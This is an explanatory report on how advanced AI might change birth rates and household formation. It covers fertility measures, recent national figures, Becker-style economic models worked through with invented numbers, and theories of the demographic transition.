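# How advanced AI could change birth rates and household formation

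## Measuring fertility and household formation, and where they stand in 2026

Advanced artificial intelligence could change how many children people have, and whether they live with a partner, because it affects much of what shapes both: pay, free time, courtship, schooling, housework and medicine. Birth rates had fallen a long way before it arrived. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, estimate that two-thirds of people live in countries where the birth rate is too low to sustain the population without migration. Separating any effect of AI from that older decline depends on how demographers count births and households.

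Widespread advanced AI means systems that can do most of the tasks in most desk jobs for much less than a person's wage, and that firms, schools, clinics and households use routinely. Robots that could do the same for physical work, such as cleaning a kitchen or minding a toddler, would be a further step. AI use in 2026 falls short of this definition, so claims about how widespread advanced AI will affect births are forecasts, but researchers can try to measure the effects so far of the chatbots that came into general use after late 2022.

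### How demographers count births

The most quoted fertility figure is the total fertility rate (TFR), the number of children a woman would have if she experienced a given year's birth rates at every age. Statisticians calculate it by dividing the births to women of each age by the number of women of that age, then adding up the results from about age 15 to 49. The TFR describes a hypothetical woman, since real women reach each age in a different year.

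Completed fertility is the average number of children that women born in a given year have actually had by the end of their childbearing years, so it can't be measured until those years are over. *The Economics of Childlessness* (Baudin, de la Croix and Gobbi, 2026), for example, uses women born in 1968 as its benchmark for lifetime childlessness across eleven countries.

The two measures diverge when people delay having children. In a country where 100,000 women reach each age every year and every woman has two children, there are 200,000 births a year and the TFR is 2. If each year-group then has its children about five weeks (a tenth of a year) later than the group before, ten year-groups still have two million children, but over eleven years instead of ten. That makes about 182,000 births a year and a TFR of about 1.8, although every woman still has two children. This postponement effect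 lasts as long as the average age at childbirth keeps rising. When that age settles, the TFR returns to 2.

Real delays are about this large. *Wide and Shallow* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) reports that the median age at which American women first marry rose from 25.1 in 2000 to about 28 in 2023. That is slightly more than a tenth of a year per year, though marriage is only a rough guide to births. People who postpone births can also run out of time to have them. Geruso and Spears found that where completed fertility has fallen to a low level, it has not rebounded, so postponement cannot explain the whole decline.

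Replacement level is the TFR at which a population keeps its size without migration. It is a little above two because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can have children. With 105 boys born for every 100 girls, a woman needs about 2.05 births on average to have one daughter. If 98 per cent of girls survive through the childbearing years, the figure rises to about 2.09, which is why 2.1 is the usual figure for rich countries. If only 93 per cent survive, it is 2.2. Commentators at IIASA, a research institute in Austria, point out that 2.1 gives a stable population only if mortality stops falling.

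### Unions and households

Most children are born to parents in a union, meaning a marriage or a cohabiting partnership. Household formation covers entering and ending unions, as well as leaving the parental home and living alone. Marriages are easy to count because the state registers them, but counting cohabiting couples requires a rule. Statistics Finland, for example, counts two unmarried adults of opposite sex as cohabiting if they have shared a dwelling for at least three months, are not siblings and are less than 16 years apart in age. Such a rule misses same-sex couples and sometimes counts flatmates as couples, but it lets researchers follow a whole population year by year. Few countries can do this, and in many places researchers have to use the marriage rate in place of a broader measure.

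### Current figures

The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* put the global TFR at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. More than half of all countries were below 2.1.

The United States was at replacement as recently as 2007, with a TFR of 2.12. By 2024 the rate had fallen to a record low of 1.6, according to *Declining Birth Rates in the US* (Hotchkiss and Partey, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. China's rate is much lower. The UN estimates it at 1.03 for 2026, according to a table by the bank MUFG (2026).

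South Korea has had the lowest fertility rate of any large economy, but its rate is now rising. Its TFR rose by 0.05 in 2025 to 0.80, with 254,300 births, according to official data reported in The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026). The rate reached 0.9 in the third quarter of 2026, while the UN had projected 0.76 for the year. A rate of 0.9 is still less than half of what a country needs to replace its population.

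In Sweden, the change is clearest in first births. Baudin and colleagues built a yearly measure of childlessness that follows the same logic as the TFR. They take the share of childless women at each age who do not have a first child that year and multiply those shares together across all ages. The result is the chance that a woman would remain childless if that year's first-birth rates applied throughout her life. In Sweden, it rose from 12 per cent in 2010 to 25 per cent in 2024. The table shows this measure alongside completed childlessness among women born in 1968 and the share of women aged 25 to 39 in a union, all from Baudin and colleagues.

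| Country | Women 25–39 in a union, 1970 | Same, 2020 | Childless, women born in 1968 | Childless at the latest yearly rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 82% | 67% | 14% | 25% (2024) |
| United States | 84% | 66% | 13% | 24% (2023) |
| Finland | 81% | 70% | 20% | 36% (2024) |
| South Korea | 92% | 57% | 10% | 45% (2023) |

Postponement inflates the figures in the last column just as it depresses the TFR, so they are not forecasts. Some of the Korean women behind the 45 per cent figure are having children now, in their thirties.

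### Is the world below replacement?

In August 2026 the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) estimated in *Terra Incognita* that humanity had probably dropped below replacement fertility for the first time. According to a news summary of the paper, *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, they put the world TFR for 2026 at no more than 2.19, slightly below the 2.23 in the UN's central series. They calculate replacement for the world at about 2.2 rather than 2.1, because more children die in poor countries and some countries have an unusual ratio of boys to girls at birth.

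Most of the disagreement comes from how recent the data are. The UN's figure for 2026 is a projection made in 2024, and newer counts of births in Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines are lower than it projected. For Mexico, the UN has a fertility rate of 1.85 for 2026, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick use about 1.51 for 2025. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that births across 37 countries with recent data fell 1.65 million, or 9.3 per cent, short of the UN's projections. If that shortfall is for a single year, it amounts to a little over 1 per cent of the world's roughly 130 million annual births, which on its own would lower the UN's global figure from 2.23 to about 2.20. The estimate therefore does not need any unusual assumption.

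The UN's fertility figures may also be too high for two reasons that are harder to check. Many poorer countries do not register all births, so the UN fills the gaps from censuses and household surveys, and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suspect that the results overstate births in parts of Africa. The UN also assumes that fertility will rise slightly in countries where it is below two births per woman. That assumption affects projections for the coming decades more than the figure for 2026, and it helps explain why the UN's central projection has global fertility falling below replacement in about twenty years.

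The date when world fertility fell below replacement is uncertain. The margin between 2.19 and 2.2 is one-hundredth of a child, well inside the error of the underlying statistics, and the economists themselves caution against fixing on 2026. Fernández-Villaverde has given different dates. In May 2024 he thought the crossing had happened in 2023, according to *Suddenly There Aren't Enough Babies. The Whole World Is Alarmed* (2024), a piece in the University of Pennsylvania magazine Omnia. In November 2026 he wrote in *The Luxury of Children* (2026) that it came "last year". It is better established that the world rate is at or very near replacement and still falling, with the steepest recent falls in low- and middle-income countries.

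### Fewer couples, or fewer children per couple

Births can fall because fewer people form unions or because people in unions have fewer children. AI that kept people from finding partners would reduce births in the first way, while AI that made having a child more harmful to a couple's careers would do so mainly in the second.

Hudson and Moscoso Boedo split the American decline in this way, using a large government survey of how people spend their time. Among adults aged 25 to 44, the share who were married fell from 64 to 54 per cent between 2003 and 2024. The average number of children in the household of a married adult fell from 1.66 to 1.55. Multiplying the two gives the children of married couples per adult in the whole age group:

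- 2003: 0.64 × 1.66 = 1.06
- 2024: 0.54 × 1.55 = 0.84

The drop is about 0.225. The ten-point fall in the share married, multiplied by the average family size over the period (about 1.605), accounts for 0.16 of it. The fall of 0.11 in family size, multiplied by the average share married (0.59), accounts for the other 0.065. So about 70 per cent of the decline comes from fewer people being married and about 30 per cent from smaller families among those who are, which is the split that Hudson and Moscoso Boedo report.

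This is an accounting exercise, and it has some weaknesses. It leaves out children who live with unmarried parents. It counts children living at home, so someone who marries at 33 instead of 28 lowers the total for a while, even if the family ends up the same size. It also counts only marriages, not all unions. The share of these adults with no partner rose six points, from 29 to 35 per cent, while the share who were married fell ten points, so the other four points presumably went to couples living together unmarried. If the calculation used unions, the first route's share would be below 70 per cent.

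The answer for Finland is close to the opposite. Finland's TFR fell from 1.87 in 2010 to 1.35 in 2019, and a drop in first births accounted for about three-quarters of the decline. In *Less Partnering, Less Children, or Both?*, Hellstrand, Nisén and Myrskylä (2022) used the population register to follow all of the country's childless residents aged 15 to 45, some 2.5 million people, from 2000 to 2018. They estimated the yearly chances that a single person would move in with someone, that a couple would marry or separate, and that a person in each situation would have a first child. They then modelled the 2010s again with one set of chances held at its 2010 level, to see how much of the decline would disappear.

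At the 2010 chances of forming a union, separating and having a first child, 78.6 per cent of Finnish women would eventually have had a child. At the 2018 chances, 68.1 per cent would have. Holding first-birth chances at their 2010 level removed 76 per cent of that fall. Doing the same for union formation removed 21 per cent, nearly all of it through marriage and only 2 points through cohabitation, and for separations, 6 per cent. The parts overlap, so they add up to more than 100 per cent. Finns were still moving in together at close to the old rate, but more couples were staying together without having a child. Among cohabiting women aged 25, the share who had a first baby within the year fell from 9 to 6 per cent.

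The "three-quarters within unions" figure slightly overstates the share, since 17 of the 76 points belong to women who entered a union and had a baby in the same year, and 4 points to single mothers. The contrast with the United States remains after correcting for this. Part of it comes from method, because one study counts children at home and the other counts first births, but part is probably real. It is hard to infer cause from either result, because couples often marry when they want a child, so a declining desire for children can appear as a falling marriage rate.

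In Latin America, by contrast, completed fertility fell mainly because mothers had fewer children, and less because more women were childless. *Understanding Latin America's Fertility Decline* (Onofri, Berniell and colleagues, 2026) found this by comparing women born in the mid-1950s with women born in the mid-1970s. There is no reason to expect AI to affect fertility through the same route everywhere.

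### Why an effect of AI is hard to see so far

Chatbots reached the general public at the end of 2022. If couples changed their plans that winter, this could not have affected births until late 2023. The record-low American fertility rate of 1.6 is for 2024, so AI could have affected births for little more than a year by then. An effect through courtship would take longer to change birth rates, because people have to meet, move in together and decide to have a child, and the Finnish rates show how slowly couples in their mid-twenties now take that last step.

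Causes other than AI are also moving births by large amounts. *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that South Korean births rose 14.3 per cent in the first nine months of 2026 from a year earlier, the fastest growth for that period since records began in 1981. The statistics ministry pointed to more marriages, a larger population in their thirties (which raises the number of births but not the TFR) and warmer attitudes to having children. If AI had shifted Korean births by 2 or 3 per cent in either direction, nobody could distinguish its effect within a change that large.

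There is also no easy comparison group. The best evidence on earlier technologies comes from natural experiments, which use an accident of timing or geography, such as a mobile network reaching one county years before the next, to separate cause from correlation. Chatbots became available almost everywhere at once. Some people use them more than others, but heavy and light users differ in age, education and work, which also affect births.

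Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect only a small rebound as postponement ends, though they allow in their closing remarks that AI could change the outlook. There may be some hint of that in the yearly figures within a few years, first in marriages and living arrangements. Completed fertility will take much longer to measure, because a woman who was 25 when chatbots arrived will not turn 45 until about 2042.

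## The economic model of family size

Predicting how AI might affect birth rates requires some account of why couples have as many children as they do. Economists mostly treat family size as a choice about money and time, an approach Gary Becker introduced in 1960. A simple version of this model can be written as one formula, and AI could change every term in it.

### Becker's starting point

In *An Economic Analysis of Fertility*, Becker (1960) proposed analysing children as durable goods, like cars and houses, which cost a lot and give satisfaction for years. He conceded that this might seem "strained, artificial, and perhaps even immoral". He expected richer families to have slightly more children and to spend much more on each.

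Most data of the time showed the opposite, with richer couples having fewer children. In a 1941 survey of couples in Indianapolis, the poorest averaged about 2.3 children and fairly prosperous ones about 1.5. Becker argued that poorer couples knew less about contraception and so had more children than they wanted. Among couples who had planned every birth, the richest had more than twice as many children as the poorest, and a 10 per cent higher income went with about 4 per cent more children. In the wider group who had planned only their last child, the same difference in income went with less than 1 per cent more.

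Becker said little about parents' time in 1960, though he acknowledged in a footnote that the rich may value theirs more. Time became central later. *Demographic transition and post-transition population dynamics*, a review of economic models of fertility, gives two reasons why birth rates fall in Becker's theory, which he developed at length in *A Treatise on the Family* (1981). Richer parents choose to spend more on each child, and as women's wages rise, mothers give up more pay for the time they spend on children.

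### The formula

Suppose a couple could earn a total of w if neither partner ever cut back on work to raise a child. They also have non-wage income V, such as dividends or a state benefit. Each child takes a share t of the couple's working time, which costs them tw in lost earnings, and e in goods such as food, clothes and an extra bedroom. With n children they earn w(1 − tn), so the amount left for their own consumption, c, is

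c = w(1 − tn) + V − en

Moving the costs of children to the left gives

c + (tw + e)n = w + V

The right-hand side is the total income the couple could have if they never took time off for children. The bracketed term is the full cost of one child, which is lost earnings plus spending on goods.

A simple way to represent what the couple want is to let their satisfaction equal g log n + (1 − g) log c, where g is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the weight they place on children. The logarithms build in diminishing returns, so that going from one child to two adds as much satisfaction as going from two to four. The couple do best when the last dollar they spend on children adds as much satisfaction as the last dollar they spend on themselves. A dollar of consumption adds (1 − g)/c. A dollar spent on children buys 1/(tw + e) of a child, which adds g/[n(tw + e)]. Setting these equal gives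 c = (tw + e)n(1 − g)/g, and substituting that into the budget gives

n = g(w + V)/(tw + e)

The couple devote a share g of their total potential income to children, and the number of children is that amount divided by the cost of one child. Doepke, Hannusch and colleagues (2023) derive a formula of the same form in *The economics of fertility*, a long review of the field, and use it to compare older and newer theories.

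### The income effect and the opportunity cost

A pay rise increases w + V, so the couple can afford more of everything, including children. This income effect raises n. The pay rise also increases tw, the earnings they give up for each child, and this higher opportunity cost lowers n.

In this model, the income effect of higher wages outweighs the substitution effect only if e, the cost of goods for a child, is greater than tV, the share of the couple's time a child takes multiplied by their non-wage income. Suppose a couple has no non-wage income and their wages double. The earnings they lose by having a child also double, so they remain the same fraction of the couple's potential earnings. The cost of goods doesn't change, so it becomes a smaller fraction and a child is easier to afford. If raising a child took only time, a pay rise would not change the number of children they have.

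Non-wage income changes the result because it doesn't grow when wages do. For a couple who live partly on dividends, a pay rise increases the opportunity cost of a child by a larger proportion than it increases their income. With enough non-wage income, a pay rise leads them to have fewer children and a pay cut leads them to have more.

### An illustration with invented numbers

The numbers below are chosen to make the arithmetic easy. They are an illustration, not a calibration to any real population.

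Let w = 100, V = 0, t = 0.10, e = 5 and g = 0.3. If each partner has a 40-year working life, the couple have 80 working years, and each child takes a tenth of that time, or eight years of one parent's work. A child costs 10 in lost earnings and 5 in goods. The couple devote 30 of their potential income of 100 to children, so they have 2.0 children. They work 80 per cent of their available time, earn 80, spend 10 on goods for the children and keep 70 for themselves.

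Each row of the table changes the starting point in the way described and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Calculation | Children | How AI could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 × 100 / 15 | 2.0 | |
| Wages double | 0.3 × 200 / 25 | 2.4 | Workers produce more with AI and their pay rises |
| Wages and goods costs both double | 0.3 × 200 / 30 | 2.0 | Pay rises, but so do the prices of housing and other things children need |
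| Wages halve | 0.3 × 50 / 10 | 1.5 | AI does the same work for less |
| Wages halve, but V = 50 | 0.3 × 100 / 10 | 3.0 | Dividends or transfers replace the lost pay |
| Time cost falls to 0.07 | 0.3 × 100 / 12 | 2.5 | Robots or software take over some housework and childcare |
| Goods cost doubles | 0.3 × 100 / 20 | 1.5 | Parents pay more to prepare children for a harder job market |
| g falls to 0.25 | 0.25 × 100 / 15 | 1.67 | Entertainment and AI companions make life without children more attractive |

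AI could cause any of the changes in these rows, or several at once, so its effect on the number of children depends on which changes dominate. For example, if wages double while better leisure lowers g to 0.25, the couple still have 2.0 children.

The first change, a doubling of wages, involves both effects. If a child still cost 15, the income effect alone would take the couple from 2.0 children to 4.0. But the time component of a child's cost also doubles, from 10 to 20, which raises the total cost to 25 and brings the number down to 2.4.

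The couple have the most children in the row that replaces lost wages with non-wage income. They have the same 100 to divide as before, but an hour away from work now costs them half as much in lost pay. Much less than full compensation would keep their family size unchanged, since a V of about 17 is enough to return them to 2.0 children after their wages halve.

When V is 50, e equals tV, so the couple has 3.0 children at any wage. When V is higher, a wage cut increases the number of children. With V at 100, the couple would have 4.0 children at the original wage and 4.5 at half of it. If AI moved most income from wages to capital, and ordinary couples received the capital income, the usual effect of a wage cut on births could reverse.

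These responses are too large to take literally. In the formula, a 10 per cent increase in everything the couple could have produces 10 per cent more children. Research on payments to families suggests that people respond much less. *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?* (Kearney and Levine, 2026) summarises a 2020 review of two dozen studies, which found that payments adding 10 per cent to a household's budget raise birth rates by between 0.5 and 4.1 per cent. The comparison is rough because a payment made when a child is born is not the same as a lasting rise in income.

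The second and third rows also depend on how e changes, which the formula treats as given. Parents choose much of what they spend on a child, and they tend to spend more as they get richer. *Interaction between Quantity and Quality of Children* (Becker and Lewis, 1974) showed that this makes each additional child more expensive, so people may have fewer children as their incomes rise, even when they would otherwise want more.

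### What g can hide

Economists can measure changes in wages and costs, but not in the weight on children, g. They can therefore attribute any fall in births that money or time doesn't explain to a fall in g, but this doesn't identify the cause.

Kearney and Levine argue that prices and incomes are probably not enough to explain the recent decline in fertility in rich countries, and that young adults have come to give parenthood a lower priority. They also define opportunity cost to include free time, spontaneity and personal ambitions as well as lost pay. Part of their evidence is a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 71 per cent of American adults called a career they enjoy very or extremely important for a fulfilling life, while only 26 per cent said the same of having children. A single survey can't show that priorities have changed, though, and the question was about what makes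 a life fulfilling in general, not whether respondents wanted children themselves.

If AI only made films and games cheaper, the formula would predict no change in births, because with logarithms a couple devote the same share of their resources to children whatever other things cost. Births would fall only if the new entertainment reduced the weight people put on children or competed with children for time. The formula leaves out competition for time because t counts only time taken from paid work, and a parent who gives up an enjoyable evening loses no earnings. Lowering g to 0.25 is a crude way of representing both effects.

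### Whose pay changes, and who looks after the child

The formula treats the couple as one earner, which hides an important difference. Suppose that each partner could earn 50 and that the mother does all the childcare, with each child taking a fifth of her working time. A child still costs 15, and the couple still have 2.0 children. Now let one partner's pay change:

- The father's pay doubles: 0.3 × 150 / 15 = 3.0
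- The mother's pay doubles: 0.3 × 150 / 25 = 1.8
- The father's pay halves: 0.3 × 75 / 15 = 1.5
- The mother's pay halves: 0.3 × 75 / 10 = 2.25

For the mother, the father's earnings work like non-wage income. Doepke and colleagues show that in this version, an increase in her pay raises the number of children only if the goods cost of a child exceeds his wage multiplied by the share of her time a child takes. Here the goods cost is 5 and that product is 10, so higher pay for her doesn't raise the number of children. They report some support for the first of the four results. Studies that isolate an increase in men's income from other differences between families usually find that births rise.

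On this model, AI that cut the pay of mostly male occupations would lower births, while AI that cut the pay of mostly female ones could raise them. This holds only where mothers provide the care. If parents pay someone else to do it, part of the time cost becomes a money cost. In the original example, if paid care cuts the time cost per child from 0.10 to 0.05 and raises the goods cost from 5 to 10, the couple still have 2.0 children at their original wages. But they have 3.0 instead of 2.4 if their wages double, and 1.2 instead of 1.5 if their wages halve. The number of children therefore responds more to wages in families who rely on paid care, as long as the price of care doesn't change with their wages.

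Among 22 rich countries, those with higher incomes had lower fertility until the mid-1980s, but since 1987 the correlation has been positive. Doepke and colleagues think that paid and public childcare help to explain the change. They conclude that the trade-offs in the early models still exist but no longer account for most of the differences in fertility between and within rich countries.

### What the model leaves out

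The model begins with a couple, so it leaves out people who never find a partner and any effect AI might have on dating. That is a serious gap for the United States, where Hudson and Moscoso Boedo traced most of the decline in fertility to fewer marriages. *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* (Kearney and Levine, 2025) makes the more general point that people may have more or fewer children than they would choose, because they conceive by accident, can't conceive or don't find a partner who wants the same thing.

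The model can't explain childlessness either. It uses the logarithm of the number of children, which is minus infinity at zero, so a couple in the model would give up almost anything to avoid having none. Yet many women never have a child. The formula gives only an average, such as 1.5, which could describe a population in which half the couples have one child and half have two, or one in which three-quarters have two and the rest have none. Newer models therefore separate the decision to have any children from the decision about how many. The first decision matters most in Finland, where most of the decline came from first births.

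The one-period formula also leaves out the timing of births. Doepke and colleagues describe a model in which a woman can have a child early, when it interrupts the years in which she builds a career, or late, when she may no longer be able to conceive. She waits if the harm to her career from an early birth is greater than the expected loss from infertility. The more valuable early experience is to a career, the more women wait, and some of them end up without a child they wanted. In this model, AI would delay births if it made the first years of a career more valuable and bring them forward if it made those years less valuable.

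The formula also assumes that the couple knows what they will earn for life. Real couples don't, and they can't reverse the decision to have a child if things go badly. In models that include both facts, a greater risk of losing income leads couples to delay births and have fewer children, even if average pay stays the same. Fear of losing a job to AI could therefore reduce births before AI affects anyone's wages.

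The formula also treats the couple as one decision-maker, when in practice two people have to agree. Suppose a child would be worth 7 to each parent and would cost 10 in total. The combined benefit of 14 exceeds the cost, so a couple who decided as one would have the child. But if the mother bears 8 of the cost and the father 2, she is worse off by 1 and may refuse. He could promise to make it up to her later, but she has no way to hold him to it. Survey data from eleven rich countries, which Doepke and colleagues review, fit this picture. Among couples with two or more children, it is far more common for only one partner to want another baby than for both to want one, and a birth is unlikely unless both do. Machines that took over some of the mother's share of the work could therefore raise births by more than the time saved would suggest.

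Finally, couples in the model ignore what other people do. *Low Fertility Around the World* (Nakakuni, Tertilt and Yum, 2026) reviews research on social norms, including studies of immigrants' children, who face one country's wages and prices but may inherit another country's ideas about family size. American women whose parents were born abroad had about 0.2 more children for each additional child per woman in their father's home country. A study of immigrants in Germany found a corresponding figure of 0.15 after controlling for fixed differences between countries of origin, about half its estimate without that control.

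If couples copy the family sizes around them, an initial effect of AI on family size would grow. Suppose couples have 0.2 fewer children for each one-child fall in the average around them. A change that would lower family size by 0.10 children if everyone decided alone would then lower it by 0.10/(1 − 0.2), or 0.125.

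## Theories of the demographic transition and of very low fertility

The formula for family size compares couples at one moment, so it does not explain why women in most countries went from having five or more children to having two or fewer. Demographers and economists have proposed several causes for that decline, and others for why birth rates kept falling below replacement level. AI could change most of these causes, such as child mortality or the value of schooling. However, the theorists were explaining the past, so applying their theories to AI requires inference.

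### The demographic transition

For most of history birth rates and death rates were both high, and populations grew slowly. In western Europe death rates began to fall in the eighteenth century, but in most countries birth rates did not start falling until the late nineteenth century. In the meantime births far outnumbered deaths and populations grew quickly. Growth slowed once birth rates fell too. Demographers call this sequence the demographic transition.

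In 1798, Thomas Malthus expected people to respond to higher incomes by having more children, until incomes fell again. But for most of the twentieth century, incomes per person in western Europe and other developed countries grew by almost 3 per cent a year, according to *Demographic transition and post-transition population dynamics*, while family sizes shrank. Later transitions have been faster. *The Downside of Fertility* (Goldin, 2025) shows that the TFR of white Americans fell from seven to two between 1810 and 1933. India's fell from about six to below two in roughly half that time.

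### Falling child mortality

The American demographer Frank Notestein gave the classic account of the demographic transition in 1945. He argued that societies where many children died needed high birth rates to survive, and that their religions, laws and marriage customs encouraged large families. These customs outlasted the need for them, so birth rates fell later than death rates. Child deaths also gave individual couples a reason to have more births. If a quarter of children die before the age of five, a couple who want three surviving children need four births on average, and a cautious couple will have more as insurance.

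Goldin's figures for white American women give a rough estimate of how much of the fall in births better child survival could explain. In 1870 these women averaged 4.55 births, and 3.41 of those children lived to age five. By 1920 births had fallen by 1.38, to 3.17, but survivors had fallen by only 0.53, to 2.88, so better survival could account for about three-fifths of the decline. Between 1920 and 1935 births fell by another 1.05 and survivors by about 0.85, so better survival could account for only about a fifth.

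The theory's main difficulty is timing, because American birth rates had been falling since the early nineteenth century, while Goldin places most of the contribution from child survival between the 1880s and the 1920s. The theory also can't explain why couples want fewer than two children.

If AI improved medical care in places where many young children still die, births there would fall after a delay, once parents trusted that more of their children would survive. In rich countries more than 99 per cent of children already reach age five, so the theory implies almost no effect there.

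### Rising returns to schooling

*Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 2000) explains economic stagnation, the demographic transition and modern growth in a single model, which is why economists call the approach unified growth theory. At first technology improves slowly, and families use any extra income to have more children. A larger population produces more ideas, so technology improves faster. Fast change makes old skills obsolete and education more valuable, because educated people adapt more easily. Parents then pay for more schooling and have fewer children, and the better-educated generation speeds up technology again.

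Some of the best evidence comes from Prussia. Sascha Becker, Francesco Cinnirella and Ludger Woessmann (2010) compared 334 counties in 1849 and found that those with more schooling already had smaller families. Schooling in 1849 also predicted how far births fell between 1880 and 1905. The theory fits England less well, because English birth rates began their long fall only about a century after industrialisation started. In today's rich countries the state pays for much of a child's schooling, and the same review of fertility models reports that the trade-off has moved towards parents' time and careers.

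The theory's prediction for AI depends on how AI changes the value of education. If AI does the work that people now study for, schooling pays less, parents spend less on each child and births rise. If faster technological change makes adaptable, educated workers more valuable, births fall. Births could also fall if schooling paid less on average but parents competed harder to get their children into the few good jobs left, as many parents in East Asia already do.

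### The reversal of wealth flows

The Australian demographer John Caldwell, drawing on fieldwork in Nigeria, argued in 1976 that parents in farming societies gained from every extra child. Children worked from a young age and supported their parents later, so over a lifetime wealth flowed from the young to the old. Mass schooling took children out of work, made them expensive and taught families that parents should give their children more than they get back. Once wealth flows towards children, a couple who thought only about money would have no children.

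American history offers some support for the theory that birth rates fell because wealth began to flow from parents to children instead of from children to parents. Goldin lists the declining use of young workers on farms among the causes of smaller families, along with parents' greater ability to save in financial assets instead of relying on their children. But the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan (1994) measured the food that people produced and ate in three South American societies with large families, and found that wealth flowed from parents to children there too. If that was common before the transition, a reversal of the flow cannot have caused it.

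Where old people still depend on their children, AI that cared for the old or funded their pensions would remove a reason to have children. That reason has mostly disappeared in rich countries. But children would cost their parents more if AI left young adults unable to earn and their parents had to support them for longer.

### The spread of norms and birth control

From the 1960s, Princeton researchers led by Ansley Coale collected birth records for hundreds of European provinces in the European Fertility Project. They found that births within marriage began to fall across most of the continent within a few decades around 1900, in both industrial and farming regions. Births tended to start falling at similar times in provinces that shared a language or religion. In Belgium, they fell earlier in French-speaking districts than in Dutch-speaking ones with similar economies.

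Coale concluded that fertility falls only when couples see family size as something they can choose, want fewer children and have the means to prevent births. Goldin describes access to birth control as "never sufficient and not always necessary", and the American decline of the nineteenth century happened without modern contraception.

John Brown and Timothy Guinnane argued in 2007 that the provinces studied by the Princeton European Fertility Project were too large to reveal economic causes, since one province could contain both a factory town and remote farms. The theory that birth rates fell as new ideas about family size spread also doesn't explain why small families became attractive when they did. If the theory is right, AI could affect birth rates through the ideas about family life that chatbots spread. Machine translation and widely shared chatbots could weaken the language barriers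 that once slowed such change, but whether birth rates rose or fell would depend on the ideas.

### The second demographic transition

The theories above describe a fall from many children per woman to about two, and many demographers expected it to stop there. In 1986 the demographers Ron Lesthaeghe and Dirk van de Kaa proposed that a second demographic transition had begun. They argued that people who grow up with material security care more about independence and self-expression, so they marry later or not at all, live together unmarried, separate more often, and have children only if children suit the life they want.

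Much of this happened, as cohabitation and births outside marriage became common in Scandinavia and then spread across much of Europe. But the countries that changed most did not end up with the lowest birth rates. In Japan and South Korea, where few unmarried couples have children, people who postpone marriage often remain childless. Goldin reports that 28 per cent of Japanese women born in the mid-1970s were childless at 44, compared with 13 per cent of Swedish women of similar age.

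On this theory, AI that made people richer and more secure would lead to fewer or later unions and fewer births. If AI made life less secure, the next generation might place more value on family.

### Combining work and family

Doepke and colleagues note that most women in rich countries now expect to work for most of their lives. They argue that births are higher where mothers can keep their careers, which depends on family policy, fathers who share the work, social norms and flexible jobs. They report that in the early 1970s rich countries where more women worked had fewer births, with a correlation of about −0.5, but that the correlation later turned positive and has settled at about 0.4.

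Policies that help parents to work have nevertheless had small effects. Kearney and Levine cite studies of paid leave in California, Norway, Sweden and Austria, none of which found a change in completed fertility. Estimates from another study imply that $280 billion of childcare spending would raise the American TFR only from 1.62 to 1.64. Finland's TFR fell steeply during the 2010s even though the country kept its generous childcare.

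This theory implies more births if AI makes jobs more flexible or takes over work at home, and fewer if it makes the best-paid jobs more demanding.

### Mismatch between women and men

Goldin, who won the 2023 Nobel prize in economics, also starts from women's careers, but her explanation turns on whether women can count on men to share the care of children. In her model, a woman with a degree earns H in a graduate job and would earn L in an ordinary one. A child is worth K to her. If the father shares the care, she keeps earning H, and if he doesn't, she drops to L. She can't tell beforehand which kind of man he is, but she knows the share p of men who are dependable. A child is therefore worth having if pH + (1 − p)L + K is greater than H, which means

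p > 1 − K/(H − L)

With invented values of L = 20, H = 120 and K = 50, she has a child only if more than half of men are dependable. If graduate pay rises to 220, more than three-quarters must be dependable. Better careers for women therefore reduce births unless more men become dependable. Some dependable men also go without children they want, because they cannot prove in advance that they are dependable.

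A second model explains why men may be slow to change. Goldin assumes that people's idea of the right family size comes partly from their parents' time and partly from economic conditions when they are about 20. Men give more weight to tradition, because they gain more from the old division of housework. Desired family size falls as incomes rise, so men and women disagree more when incomes rise quickly:

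men's desired family size / women's desired family size = G^(δ(m − f))

G is the number of times income has multiplied in a generation, δ is how strongly income reduces desired family size, and m and f are the weights that men and women give to tradition. Suppose δ(m − f) is 0.2. If incomes double (G = 2), men want about 15 per cent more children than women. If incomes rise eightfold (G = 8), which takes a little over 7 per cent growth a year for thirty years, men want about 52 per cent more. The less a husband does at home, the closer the couple's final number of children is to the number the wife wants.

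For evidence, Goldin compares two groups of countries. Greece, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Portugal and Spain grew very fast after the 1950s or 1960s, following decades of slow or interrupted growth. Denmark, France, Germany, Sweden, Britain and the United States grew more steadily. The first group had higher birth rates than the second in the 1970s but has had lower ones since the mid-1980s. In Japan, women did 3.1 hours a day more housework and care than men, and the TFR in 2019 was 1.36. In Italy, the gap was 3 hours and the 2019 TFR was 1.27. In Sweden and Denmark, the gap was less than an hour and the TFR was 1.7.

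Goldin compares only twelve countries and chose them partly because of their birth rates, so the contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, though she notes that the housework pattern holds among more countries. The fall in Nordic birth rates since 2010 is harder to explain this way, because men there do a relatively large share of the housework.

Some evidence suggests that societies adjust. In *The Rise of Female Autonomy and the Decline of Fertility*, Goldin (2026) reports that American women born in 1975 had more children than those born in 1955. Among graduates, childlessness fell from 28 per cent of women born in 1955 to 17.5 per cent of those born in 1974. Goldin suggests that the earlier women, the first to enter law, medicine and business in large numbers, may have waited until it was biologically too late to have children.

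This theory predicts that a sudden boom caused by AI would widen the gap between what men and women want and lower births, especially where men do the least at home. Births would rise if AI reduced the extra pay in graduate jobs. In the example, cutting that pay from 120 to 95 means that only a third of men need to be dependable. Machines that did the care fathers leave undone would also raise births.

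### Shifting priorities

As the previous section described, Kearney and Levine argue that young adults now give parenthood a lower priority. They base much of this argument on differences between generations. American women born after the mid-1980s have had fewer children at every age than women born earlier, whereas a recession or a rise in rents would affect women of all ages in the same years. NBER's *Declining Fertility in Wealthy Nations* reports that the share of women childless at 30 has reached close to half or more in the youngest generations in every rich country studied.

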